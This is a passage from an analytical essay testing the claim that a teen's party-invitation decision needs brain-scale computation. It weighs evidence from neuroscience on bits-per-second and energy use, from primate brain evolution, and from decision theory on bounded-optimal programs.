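However, attributing all of the brain's activity to the decision includes activity that is very unlikely to represent anything. The brain continues to control heartbeat and hormones throughout the afternoon. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka also cite work suggesting that neurons have to fire occasionally to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. These firings would count as synaptic events in Hastings's calculation even if they carried no information. The energy studies therefore leave the share that belongs to Bob very uncertain, and it could be lower or higher than 5%.

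### Ten bits a second

Another way to judge the share is by how much information a person's decisions contain. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about 10^9.

They start from the range of things a person might do in the next second, and then remove the variation that makes no difference to the task. In symbols, the information is

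I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here H(A) measures the uncertainty about the person's next action A, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty left when an observer knows the context C, including the task and everything the person has done so far. When a typist copies a manuscript, it matters which key she presses but not whether she holds it down for 91 or 92 milliseconds. A fast typist types two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits a second.

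Feats of perception and memory give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so perceiving the state of one means taking in about 65 bits. In 2023 Tommy Cherry inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which means he took in about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits a second. The rates in Zheng and Meister's full table range from about 5 bits a second for choosing which button to press to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

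Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, a colour-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second. The ratio between this input and behaviour is about 100 million, but it is lower if the input is measured at the nerve from the eye to the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that this nerve carries at most 10^8 bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an estimate of about 10^7, based on recordings of guinea pig retinas.

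Ten bits a second comes to 180,000 bits over Carl's afternoon, or about 22 kilobytes. His verdict on Bob is at most one bit. Both are tiny next to 10^18 or more synaptic events, so it may seem that nearly all the brain's activity was wasted or was about something else.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the rate at which people produce information doesn't limit the amount of computation behind it. Whether a 300-digit number is prime is also a one-bit question, and answering it takes a great many operations. At most, the estimate limits how much Carl can deliberately take in and express about Bob during the afternoon. It leaves out what Carl already knows, which may be the most important part.

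Zheng and Meister have a more direct reason to think that decisions take little computation. They describe a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how macaque monkeys make simple judgments about what they see. On the generous assumption that each neuron had 10^4 inputs, each firing 10 times a second, the circuit would process less than 4 × 10^12 synaptic events in five hours, far below the losing Carl's 10^15. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that there is no useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions, needs a billion neurons.

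But the circuit only weighs evidence that other parts of the brain have prepared. Given a signal for "invite" and another for "don't invite", 2,000 neurons may be enough to pick the stronger one. They could not work out from a year of conversations that Bob gets on with everybody except the host's cousin. Most of the computation may go into producing those two signals. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain might need its billions of neurons to switch quickly between thousands of small tasks that each use different information.

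Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the 10-bit estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Xie and Alanwar report a published comment in which he and Andrew Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. This criticism supports the objection to Hastings, because it implies that most of the brain does work other than deliberate choice.

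The rate may also vary more than the estimate suggests. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that earlier claims of a constant rate came from experiments with simple choices. They studied people tracking something by eye and hand, counted only the information people used to correct errors, and found that it increased with the difficulty of the task. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated just 3 to 4 bits a second for the mental control that selects what to attend to. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that all existing estimates come from people using an ordinary body to do a fixed task. Nobody knows how to count the bits in a teenager's thinking when he imagines how an evening might go, because he has no fixed task.

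### Choice signals across the brain

If a small circuit made decisions without the rest of the brain, signals about a choice should appear in only a few places. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, looked for such signals throughout the mouse brain. Its 2025 paper in Nature, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, reports recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Twelve laboratories trained the mice on the same task, in which the mice responded to something they saw and received a reward.

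Signals about the picture appeared first, and briefly, in areas known to process vision. Activity then built up in some midbrain and hindbrain regions, which also carried information about the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. In the preprint *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick in complicated sequences and could read details of the movements from neurons in more than 20 regions.

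These results count against dividing the brain neatly into a small part that decides and a large part that is not involved. They are weaker evidence that the decision needs every region that carries a signal about it. A region may carry such a signal because it helps to make the choice, because it is preparing the muscles, or because it receives information about a choice made elsewhere. To learn which regions the decision needs, researchers have to switch them off and see whether the choices get worse.

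Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one of the brain's two hemispheres. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (2019), scanned six adults who had the operation in childhood. All six functioned well, with intact language. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks of regions that are active together, and the connections between different networks were stronger than in other people.

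In a larger study, *With childhood hemispherectomy, one hemisphere can support—but is suboptimal for—word and face recognition* (2022), Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested how well such patients recognise faces and words. The patients' accuracy averaged above 80%, but was significantly below that of people with both hemispheres, whichever side the surgeons had removed.

People can recognise faces, hold conversations and live among others with about half the usual cerebral hemispheres, which is good evidence that the ordinary human brain isn't the smallest one that could manage these things. But that is a reduction of only about twofold, and less if one counts neurons, because most of them are in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, which the operation leaves in place. Refuting Hastings on the corrected count requires a reduction of at least 5,000-fold. The patients also had the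 operation young, when the brain reorganises most easily, and the six in Kliemann's study had recovered well.

### The cost of the decision and the cost of the agent

Even if most of Carl's brain activity was unrelated to his decision about Bob, Hastings can reply that Carl could not do without it. Before deciding, Carl has to recognise Bob, follow what other people say about him and remember what happened at the last party. Afterwards he has to walk over and invite him. Excluding the unrelated activity reduces the computation attributed to the decision, but not the computation Carl needs to function. If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that movement occupies most of the nervous system, a machine that has to do everything Carl does could need a very large amount of computation even if its decisions about parties needed almost none.

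This reply defends the conclusion about whole agents well, but it makes the party irrelevant. The claim is now that seeing, remembering and moving need a brain's worth of computation, and competition for popularity is poor evidence about the least computation a machine needs to recognise a face. The reply also applies only to agents that need all of Carl's abilities. A program that reads messages about Bob and answers yes or no does not need to walk or keep its balance.

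Brains and machines also differ in when they have to use energy. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka stress that a mammal can't save much energy by not thinking, since most of its neurons stay active anyway. A computer that has finished thinking about Bob can turn to another user's question or switch off. Carl's total for the afternoon includes five hours of keeping his brain alive, while the total for a machine that thought about Bob for a minute would include only that minute.

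### Does an afternoon of pondering mean that the decision needs one?

The remaining factor in the count is how long the decision takes. Hastings took the hours people spend on social questions as a sign that the brain is tuned for such questions. If those hours also lead to better decisions, Carl will make a worse one by stopping after a few seconds.

The energy measurements weaken one reason for believing that the hours of thinking must be useful. If hard thinking used a lot of extra energy, one might expect evolution to have removed pointless pondering. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka infer from the small energy use that there has been little selection pressure against thinking that brings no obvious reward. Thinking can still have other disadvantages. Carl loses an afternoon in which he could have been making friends, and Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka add that an animal may be exposed to predators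 or miss a meal while it thinks.

Experiments suggest that people often spend too long on hard choices. In *Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (2016), Bastiaan Oud and colleagues gave people choices in which the options were sometimes close in value. It's hard to tell which of two nearly equal options is better, but choosing the worse one makes little difference. The participants still spent too much time on these choices and too little on those where a mistake would have mattered more. They used their time better when the experimenters cut them off after they had taken too long.

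By that reasoning, Carl may spend an afternoon deciding whether to invite Bob mainly because inviting him and not inviting him look about equally good. He would invite his best friend, and leave out his worst enemy, without any thought.

However, the choice between options that look equally good can still matter a great deal. Suppose inviting Bob is equally likely to make the party 10 points better or 10 points worse. The average gain is zero, the same as for leaving him out. But if Carl could work out which would happen, he would invite Bob only in the good case, and his average gain would be 5 points. Long pondering is worthwhile here if it brings Carl closer to the answer.

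In *One and Done? Optimal Decisions From Very Few Samples* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues start from evidence that people often seem to decide by imagining one or a few possible outcomes, drawn roughly in proportion to how likely each is, instead of weighing all the possibilities. They show that if each imagined outcome, or sample, takes time, deciding on very few samples can be the best policy in the long run.

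Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a person makes many choices between two options, and the chance that the first is better is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If they knew the exact chance each time, they would choose the better option in 75% of cases. If they drew one sample and acted on it, they would be right in 67%, and if they drew three and followed the majority, in 70%. In the time it takes to make one choice with three samples, they could make three choices with one sample each and get two right on average, compared with 0.7 for the single choice.

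The losing Carl's 10^15 operations cover at most a few seconds of whole-brain activity at the corrected rate. That might be long enough to imagine Bob at the party once. If imagining the party once is nearly as good a guide as imagining it repeatedly for an afternoon, Carl can reduce the computation for his decision by a factor of thousands while using the brain he already has. The example would then fail even without a cleverer algorithm.

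Vul's analysis doesn't prove this. It counts samples, and a realistic sample of a party with twenty guests might take Carl several minutes to construct. It also assumes that time saved on one choice is useful for others, but Carl may have a free afternoon and only one party to plan. A mistake with lasting consequences would justify more samples, too. Still, the analysis gives a reason why a sensible person might stop early, so we can't presume that a quick decision is a bad one.

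Hastings might also hope that Carl's brain works on the decision about Bob while Carl thinks about other things. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported in 2006 that people made better complex choices, for example between cars with many features, after a period of distraction than after a period of deliberate thought. This would have been a reason to count brain activity outside conscious pondering as part of the decision. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested the claim on 399 people in *On making the right choice* (2015) and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed the earlier experiments and found that only studies with small samples had reported the advantage. Background processing may still occur, but the earlier experiments are no longer good evidence that it improves a choice.

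Hastings is right that people talk about each other a great deal. Robin Dunbar and colleagues listened to conversations in relaxed settings for *Human Conversational Behavior* (1997) and found that social topics took up about two-thirds of the time. But most of the talk was about people's relationships and experiences, and very little of it involved asking for or giving advice. Friends who talk for six hours before the prom may be enjoying each other's company or strengthening their friendship more than working out a decision.

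They may also be exchanging news, and how long that takes has little to do with computation. Speech carries about 39 bits a second by the estimate that Zheng and Meister cite, so a six-hour call conveys at most about 840,000 bits, or roughly 100 kilobytes. Carl may need all of it to judge how Bob will get on with the other guests, but the call takes six hours because people speak slowly. A machine could read a transcript in far less time.

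## Evolutionary evidence: whether the brain was shaped for social decisions

Hastings chose a party invitation as the example because it seems to be the kind of decision for which evolution prepared the brain. The example helps the argument only if evolution tuned the brain for social decisions and if no other method could make them with much less computation. Research on primates and human ancestors partly supports the first claim. The second needs separate evidence, because even a brain that evolved only to choose friends might use much more computation than the task requires.

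### The social brain hypothesis

The social brain hypothesis holds that large brains evolved mainly to handle the demands of living in bonded groups. Its best-known advocate, Robin Dunbar, found in a study that most everyday conversation concerns social matters. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) complain that people use the name for many vaguer ideas, and restate the hypothesis in two steps. First, primates live together to solve an ecological problem, mainly the threat of predators. Second, they need large brains to hold their groups together, which is hard. Some members want to keep feeding while others want to rest, so the group drifts apart unless somebody gives way. Members also compete for food, and the stress of living close together lowers females' fertility.

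Hastings's picture of high school politics is closer to an older theory, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains to outwit each other over food and mates. Dunbar and Shultz doubt that this explains primate brains in general. Hoofed mammals that gather in loose herds on rich pasture have just as many neighbours to exploit, yet they did not evolve large brains. Constant exploitation would also tend to break groups up. If Dunbar and Shultz are right, Carl is better adapted to staying friends with Bob than to calculating how Bob would affect Carl's popularity, though an invitation can involve both.

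Among monkeys and apes, species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, and the relationship holds for many measures of the brain. Among other mammals and birds, species that form lasting pairs tend to have larger brains than species that don't, but group size does not predict brain size in this way. Brain scans show that some frontal and temporal regions are larger in people and macaques with more social contacts.

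### How researchers compare species

Big animals have big brains regardless of how social they are. Among primates, body mass explains around 80% of the variation in brain size (on a logarithmic scale), according to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022). Researchers therefore ask which aspects of diet or social life explain the rest.

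Researchers also have to allow for shared ancestry. Two closely related monkey species may both have large brains and live in large groups because their common ancestor did. Counting them as two independent cases would overstate the evidence for a link between brain size and group size. They therefore use the family tree to estimate how similar each pair of species should be through descent alone, and give close relatives less weight.

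Even with both corrections, a correlation doesn't show what caused what. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups. Group size and diet are also crude measures. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* notes that animals don't inherit either one directly, but inherit traits such as tolerance, aggression and digestion, which together affect how they live.

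### Diet or friends?

In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size, while their measures of social life did not. The evidence had favored the social explanation for years, but most of the studies supporting it used fewer than 50 species.

Later studies of primates found a larger role for social life. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) compared 83 primate and 85 carnivore species. Among primates, ecological factors predicted brain size clearly better than social ones, but the best overall model still included group size. In that model, doubling group size is associated with a brain about 3% larger, other things being equal. The best model for the neocortex, the region the social brain hypothesis emphasizes most, included no social measure. Among carnivores, the study found no support for the hypothesis.

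Grabowski and colleagues studied 128 primate species with a different statistical method. The usual method in effect assumes that a species adapts instantly to a new way of life. They instead modelled brain size as changing partly at random while selection moves it towards an optimum, which depends on diet and social life. If y is brain size (as a logarithm) and θ is the optimum, the part due to selection is

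dy/dt = −α(y − θ)

The larger α is, the faster the species adapts. The expected gap halves every ln 2/α years.

After accounting for body size, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the remaining variation in brain size. Moving from a solitary life to groups in which both sexes have several mates was associated with a roughly threefold increase in relative brain size over the 73 million years that the family tree covers. A diet of leaves was associated with smaller brains. Doubling group size lowered brain size by 2.7% over the same period, an effect that came from lemurs and their relatives. The kind of society therefore seems to matter more than group size.

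The effect of diet on brain size does not show that foraging requires more thought than social life. Leaf-eaters need a large gut, which may leave less energy for the brain. A species might need a large brain for its social life but be able to support one only on a richer diet. Dunbar and Shultz also distinguish what a large brain is for from what makes it possible.

Results may also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* uses daily travelling distance as a measure of how hard it is to find food, and population density as a measure of social demands. The two measures had similar effects on the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. The effect of population density on another prefrontal region was not statistically significant. If evolution shaped some regions for social life and others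 for finding food, the full count of Carl's synaptic events includes events in many regions that social competition did little to shape.

Octopuses and squid show that large brains can evolve with very little social life. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Many of these species live alone, die after breeding once and eat each other. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, gathered data on 79 species and tested preregistered predictions. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water. The association between sociality and brain size was slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Social life is therefore not necessary for a large brain, but human brains could still have grown for social reasons.

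### Better social skill without a larger brain

The comparisons so far use brain size as a stand-in for ability. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested ability directly in 96 lemurs from six species.

In the social task, two people each sat behind a piece of food. One could see the food, and the other had turned away or had a band over their eyes. The person who could see took the food away if the lemur approached, so the lemur had to choose the other person to get any. Ring-tailed lemurs, which live in groups of about 16, chose correctly 75% of the time. Ruffed lemurs, which live in groups of about 5, scored 48%, no better than guessing. Across the six species, accuracy was about 1.65 percentage points higher for each additional group member.

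The other task tested self-control. The lemurs saw food inside a transparent tube and had to reach in from the side instead of straight at the food. Group size didn't predict how well a species did, and lemurs that were good at one task were not noticeably better at the other. One would expect this pattern if group living had sharpened social skills in particular.

Six species is a very small sample. Without the ring-tailed lemurs, the relationship remained only when one person had turned their back completely. The lemurs in the study lived at a research centre in groups roughly typical of their species, so those from larger groups may have had more practice.

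But brain size did not predict performance on either task, and on the social task the species with relatively larger brains tended to do worse. Hastings's argument depends on good social decisions requiring a lot of computation. If these results are right, evolution can improve at least one social skill without making the brain larger, perhaps by changing how it is organised or what the animal pays attention to.

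### Models of how the human brain grew

Comparing living species cannot settle why brain size tripled in the human lineage in about four million years, so Mauricio González-Forero and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the brain and body could have grown and evolved.

Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and the model bases the amount on real measurements. But a larger brain lets her learn and remember more skills, which she uses to get energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. She can forage alone (ecological), forage with a partner (cooperative), outsmart another individual, or join a partner to outsmart another pair. The researchers vary the mix of challenges and see what brain size evolves.

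In 2018 González-Forero and Andy Gardner reported that their model best reproduced human-sized brains and bodies when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% were cooperative and 10% were between groups. This mixture included no competition between individuals, the kind of challenge Hastings describes. The figures do not mean that cooperation caused 30% of the growth. Cooperation favoured smaller brains in the model, because an animal could rely on its partner's brain instead of growing a larger one.

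Competition between individuals started arms races, in which each animal needed a larger brain because the others had one. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) explains that these races did not lead to stable brains and bodies of human size, because the brains used too much energy. Human-sized brains required difficult ecological challenges and a way for skilled individuals to keep learning useful things, perhaps from others' accumulated knowledge.

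The 2024 version follows the evolution step by step, from an adult brain of about 0.6 kilograms to one of 1.3 kilograms. Selection in the model acts directly only on the number of ovarian follicles that are almost ready to release an egg, not on brain size, because fertility in the model is proportional to the number of these follicles. The brain evolves to be larger because genes that put more energy into it also lead to more follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call human brain size in the model a by-product of selection for fertility.

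This result poses only a limited challenge to the premise that evolution tuned the brain. A larger brain helps a simulated female learn skills, the skills bring her food, and the food supports her fertility, so evolution still favours the brain, in the ordinary sense, for what it does. Direct selection is absent because the model's definition of fitness holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles. González-Forero claims that direct selection on the brain is unnecessary to reproduce the fossil record, and notes that an earlier study reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions.

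The model is evidence against the idea that outwitting peers made the human brain large. It is weaker evidence about whether friendship did, because all its challenges concern getting energy and it does not explicitly include managing relationships.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) gives social life a different role. It proposes that brains grew to store and manage useful knowledge that animals work out for themselves or copy from others, such as knowledge about food, tools or other animals. In the paper's simulation, a larger brain lowers an individual's chance of survival, but the extra knowledge it can hold raises that chance. Under a narrow range of conditions, individuals copy each other so accurately that knowledge builds up over generations. Larger brains then become more useful because there is more to learn, and individuals with larger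 brains add still more knowledge.

On this view, evolution shaped Carl's brain to spend years learning from other people. Dunbar and Shultz also stress learning, and say people may need up to two decades to acquire their social skills. A brain that evolved this way would be good at social decisions, but its size would reflect both the computation one decision takes and how much it has to learn and remember over a lifetime.

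*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* observes that formal models of both the cultural and the Machiavellian accounts can produce runaway brain growth. So runaway growth in a model is not enough to show which process shaped human ancestors. Overall, the evidence makes it reasonable to think that social life helped shape the human brain, but gives little reason to single out competition for popularity.

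### What natural selection can and cannot optimise

But if Hastings is entirely right that social decisions were the main reason the human brain grew, would the brain make those decisions with nearly the least possible computation?

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg consider a similar inference in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), an essay on drugs and other ways of enhancing human abilities. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" asks anyone who suggests an enhancement to explain why people haven't already evolved that way if it would really be an improvement. Hastings's fourth premise implies much the same challenge for anyone who thinks that a method needing less computation exists.

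Bostrom and Sandberg allow three kinds of good answer: evolution may have been unable to make the change, the tradeoffs may have been different in the past, or the change may serve something people value that did not help their ancestors reproduce. Someone who claimed that a small genetic change could let Carl decide equally well with a thousandth of his neurons would have trouble giving any of these answers. At least the first two are available to someone who claims that a computer program could do it.

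Evolution works by small inherited changes, and selection tends to remove those that make an animal worse off. An engineer can throw away a whole method and start again. Karatsuba's multiplication method, for example, gives wrong answers unless all its steps are in place. Selection is unlikely to give a brain a better method if many such steps have to appear at once. Brains are also made of living cells, which ruled out the fast arithmetic and pooled experience that a program can use.

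*Collective action and the collaborative brain* reports that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and that large heads make birth difficult. Grabowski and colleagues cite a peak during childhood of about 66% of resting energy use. Selection therefore favours a brain that needs less food, fits through the birth canal and matures in reasonable time. Reducing the number of operations brings no separate advantage. Since most of Carl's neurons stay active whether or not he is thinking about Bob, a method that needed a tenth of the operations might save him almost no food, unless it also let him grow a smaller brain.

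A brain must also serve many purposes at once. Let b be brain size, let B₁(b), B₂(b) and so on be the benefits it brings in different tasks, and let each extra gram cost c. Selection for the best overall balance favours larger brains until

B₁′(b) + B₂′(b) + … = c

where each B′ is the benefit of one more gram for that task. At this point another gram would cost as much as it brings in. The equation describes the best size for all the tasks together, and does not give the least computation that any one of them requires. Dunbar and Shultz think that the same general abilities, such as comparing possible outcomes and resisting impulses, serve both social life and foraging, so the best size depends on the benefits in both.

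The models behind the cultural brain hypothesis assume, as Basava and colleagues put it, that an organism should have the smallest brain that allows it to thrive, because larger brains require more resources. This is a sensible starting point for a model of animals, but it supports Hastings less than it may seem to. It is an assumption rather than a finding, and it concerns the smallest brain that evolution can produce from neurons, while C_min covers every possible program.

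Brains may not have evolved to their optimal size. In Grabowski and colleagues' best model for all primates, brain size would take about 190 million years to move halfway to its optimum, far longer than primates have existed. The estimate is very uncertain, with a lower limit of about 31 million years. Grabowski and colleagues interpret it to mean that many species are still far from the brain size that would suit their way of life. The monkeys of Central and South America are an exception, since their brain size would move halfway to its optimum in only about 1.3 million years.

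Success under natural selection is therefore poor evidence that no program could use thousands of times less computation than the brain, though none of this proves that such a program exists.

### If rivals set the budget

Hastings might give up the idea that the brain is efficient and argue from competition instead. If a teenager's rank depends on out-thinking other teenagers, then Carl needs a lot of computation because his rivals use a lot.

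A simple model shows what follows. Carl and one rival compete for a prize worth V. Carl spends x on thinking, his rival spends y, each unit costs c, and Carl wins with probability x/(x + y). His expected gain is

V·x/(x + y) − c·x

He does best when V·y/(x + y)² = c. His rival faces the same problem, so in equilibrium x = y = V/(4c).

With a prize of 40 and a cost of 1 per unit, each rival spends 10 and wins half the time. Each would also win half the time if both spent 1, but then either could gain by spending more. If the prize rises to 80, both spend 20, although the decisions are no harder than before. The amount they spend therefore reflects what it takes to win, which depends on the prize, the cost and the rival, rather than the least computation needed to decide competently.

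This helps Hastings in one way. Popularity is relative, and the original claim was that the low-budget Carl would lose, not that he would make foolish decisions. If his rival uses 10 units of thinking and Carl uses 1, Carl wins one time in eleven. However, the model assumes that a unit of thinking is worth the same to both of them. With a method ten times as effective per unit, Carl could use 1 unit and still win half the time. An arms race gives him a good reason to look for such a method, but it provides no evidence about whether one exists.

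Simulations show that social competition can start an arms race in intelligence. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) let artificial neural networks evolve while playing social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Selection for good decisions in these games could favour more intelligent networks, and intelligent strategies then created pressure for still more intelligent ones.

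In *The Dynamics of Machiavellian Intelligence* (2006), Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose simulated males competing for females. Males with larger brains and better learning abilities could acquire more effective strategies. Brain capacity grew slowly at first and then very fast, until the drawbacks of a still larger brain stopped the growth. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses this simulation to illustrate that many kinds of skill could drive such growth, as long as they are mentally demanding, spread by accurate copying and help those who have them reproduce.

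In the males' contest, as in the equation for Carl and his rival, the resources needed for more thinking determine where growth stops. If brain tissue had needed less energy, larger brains could have evolved even if the females had been no harder to win. So if an arms race produced the human brain, its size would be an especially bad guide to the minimum. But in González-Forero's model, which uses measured energy requirements, competition between individuals never produced a stable brain of human size.

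### Looks, money and the strength of selection

If popularity depends largely on looks and parents' money, as the reply claims, then good social decisions make little difference to who succeeds, so selection on the quality of those decisions is weak.

Suppose that the quality of people's decisions explains 10% of the variation in their popularity, and that popularity explains 10% of the variation in how many children they have. Each corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. If decisions affect the number of children only through popularity, the correlation between decision quality and number of children is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.1. People who decide unusually well would have only slightly more children than average.

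The reply most weakens the claim that a Carl with little computation must lose. If his popularity comes mainly from his looks and his parents' house, he can make rather bad decisions about guests and remain popular. He could then need very little computation to stay as popular as he is, however much good decisions require.

The reply is less convincing as an argument that evolution never tuned the brain for such decisions. A small advantage can have large effects if selection continues in the same direction for thousands of generations. The reply also describes a modern school. Hunter-gatherers who carried their possessions with them had much less wealth to pass on to their children, though looks and strength could still have mattered.

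Weak selection, however, leaves small inefficiencies in place. A standard rule in population genetics is that chance matters more than selection when a mutation's advantage is below about 1/(2N), where N is the effective number of breeding individuals. Geneticists often put N at around 10,000 for human ancestors, which makes the threshold about 1 in 20,000. A mutation that made party decisions more efficient but increased the number of surviving children by a smaller fraction than that would spread or disappear mostly by luck. The brain could therefore lack many such savings, even if mutations could have produced each one.

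There is evidence that social ties affect survival and reproduction. Dunbar and Shultz cite studies in which female baboons with more social partners lived longer and had more offspring, and they report that the size and quality of people's social networks are among the most important influences on health and lifespan. This makes it plausible that natural selection favored friendship for reasons beyond status. But the baboon studies counted partners, and a female may attract partners because she is healthy or strong, which could also explain why she lives longer and has more offspring. The direct evidence that good decisions improve survival and reproduction concerns food. In a study of six young female baboons, those whose diet came closer to the best available one lived longer and had more offspring. The sample is very small, but the researcher measured how well the animals chose, which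 the studies of social partners did not.

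## Theory: the cost of finding a good policy and the cost of using it

The main objection in a reply to Hastings is that Carl has only one school career in which to practise, whereas evolution had thousands of generations to shape people's social instincts. Carl normally gets at most four years of episodes to learn from, so his policy is probably far from the best one. A robot could start with a policy for maximising popularity that many other robots had worked out in many other high schools. The reply claims that a nearly optimal policy should greatly outperform Carl even with little compute. It adds that the cast of the reality show *Jersey Shore* got by on very simple strategies, such as constantly starting fights.

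The reply contains two claims, that a machine could find a better policy than Carl's and that it could run this policy with little computation. Either could be true without the other. A policy discovered using a million robots might still need a long calculation for each guest, while one that needs almost no calculation might be worse than Carl's.

### Lookup tables, planning and rules

The policy that takes the least computation to use is a lookup table, which lists every possible situation with the best action beside it. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe a guest and the party. These facts have 2^30, or about a billion, possible combinations, and a table with one bit for each takes up 134 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. To decide about Bob, the program reads the 30 facts and looks up the matching row. But with 300 facts, the table needs about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than there are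 atoms in the observable universe. If such a table could be built, using it to make a decision would still take only a few hundred steps.

At the other extreme, a program stores no answers and plans each party from scratch. With 20 possible guests, there are about a million guest lists. If an evening has ten turning points, each with five possible outcomes, each list can lead to about 10 million evenings. Checking them all means scoring about 10^13 evenings. At 100 FLOP per evening, that takes about 10^15 FLOP, which is the losing Carl's entire budget.

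Most useful policies lie between these extremes. If Carl rates each guest from 1 to 100 on three things, a full table has a million rows, but his rule of adding up weighted ratings needs only three stored weights. The rule can be this short because the answer stays the same across large regions of the table and changes only at the boundary between them. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves more generally that, for large enough problems that meet its assumptions about structure, describing the best policy takes about as many bits as describing its boundaries.

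Whether the reply is correct therefore depends partly on how often small changes in the guests change the right decision. If they rarely do, a short rule may be enough. If one old quarrel between two guests can reverse the decision, the boundaries between decisions are complicated and the rule has to be long.

### The best program for a given machine

Computer scientists can define exactly how well an agent can do with limited computation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) contrasts this standard, called bounded optimality, with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best action at every instant, as if thinking took no time. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time.

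They propose judging programs instead of actions. Let M be a machine with a certain speed and memory, let L_M be the set of all programs it can run, and let V(l, M, E) be how well program l does on average when M runs it in the environments E. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments. C_min is the budget of the smallest machine whose bounded-optimal program reaches the required performance. In these terms, Hastings claims that even the bounded-optimal program loses on a machine limited to 10^15 operations per decision.

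The definition leaves out the work of finding l_opt, so a program can be bounded-optimal even if thousands of robots needed years to discover it. The definition also depends on the machine, so even if evolution had made Carl's brain bounded-optimal, we could infer nothing from that about programs for other machines.

Russell and Subramanian identified the best program for some simple cases. Suppose an agent has a list of ready-made procedures, each with a known running time t and quality q. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each minute of running time instead lowers the value of the result by c, the best program runs the procedure with the highest q − ct.

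Suppose Carl's hunch takes 1 minute and is right 60% of the time, asking a friend takes 30 minutes and is right 70% of the time, and pondering takes 300 minutes and is right 72% of the time. If his only constraint is that he must decide by this evening, he should ponder. If each minute spent is as bad for him as losing a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, the three options score 59.9, 67 and 42, and he should ask the friend. Bounded optimality is a precise way to state Hastings's question, but answering it is hard because nobody has a list of all the procedures for choosing party guests, let alone knows how good each one is.

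### What a thousand robots could learn

The reply is strongest on how much experience Carl lacks. Suppose he can invite people privately or in front of their friends. Private invitations succeed 50% of the time and public ones 55%, but he doesn't know this. He wants a test with only a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The standard formula for the number of trials of each option is

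n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

He needs about 3,120 invitations altogether. If he faces 100 such choices at school and tries each method 50 times, the difference he observes will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, which is twice the difference he is looking for. He will prefer the better method roughly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

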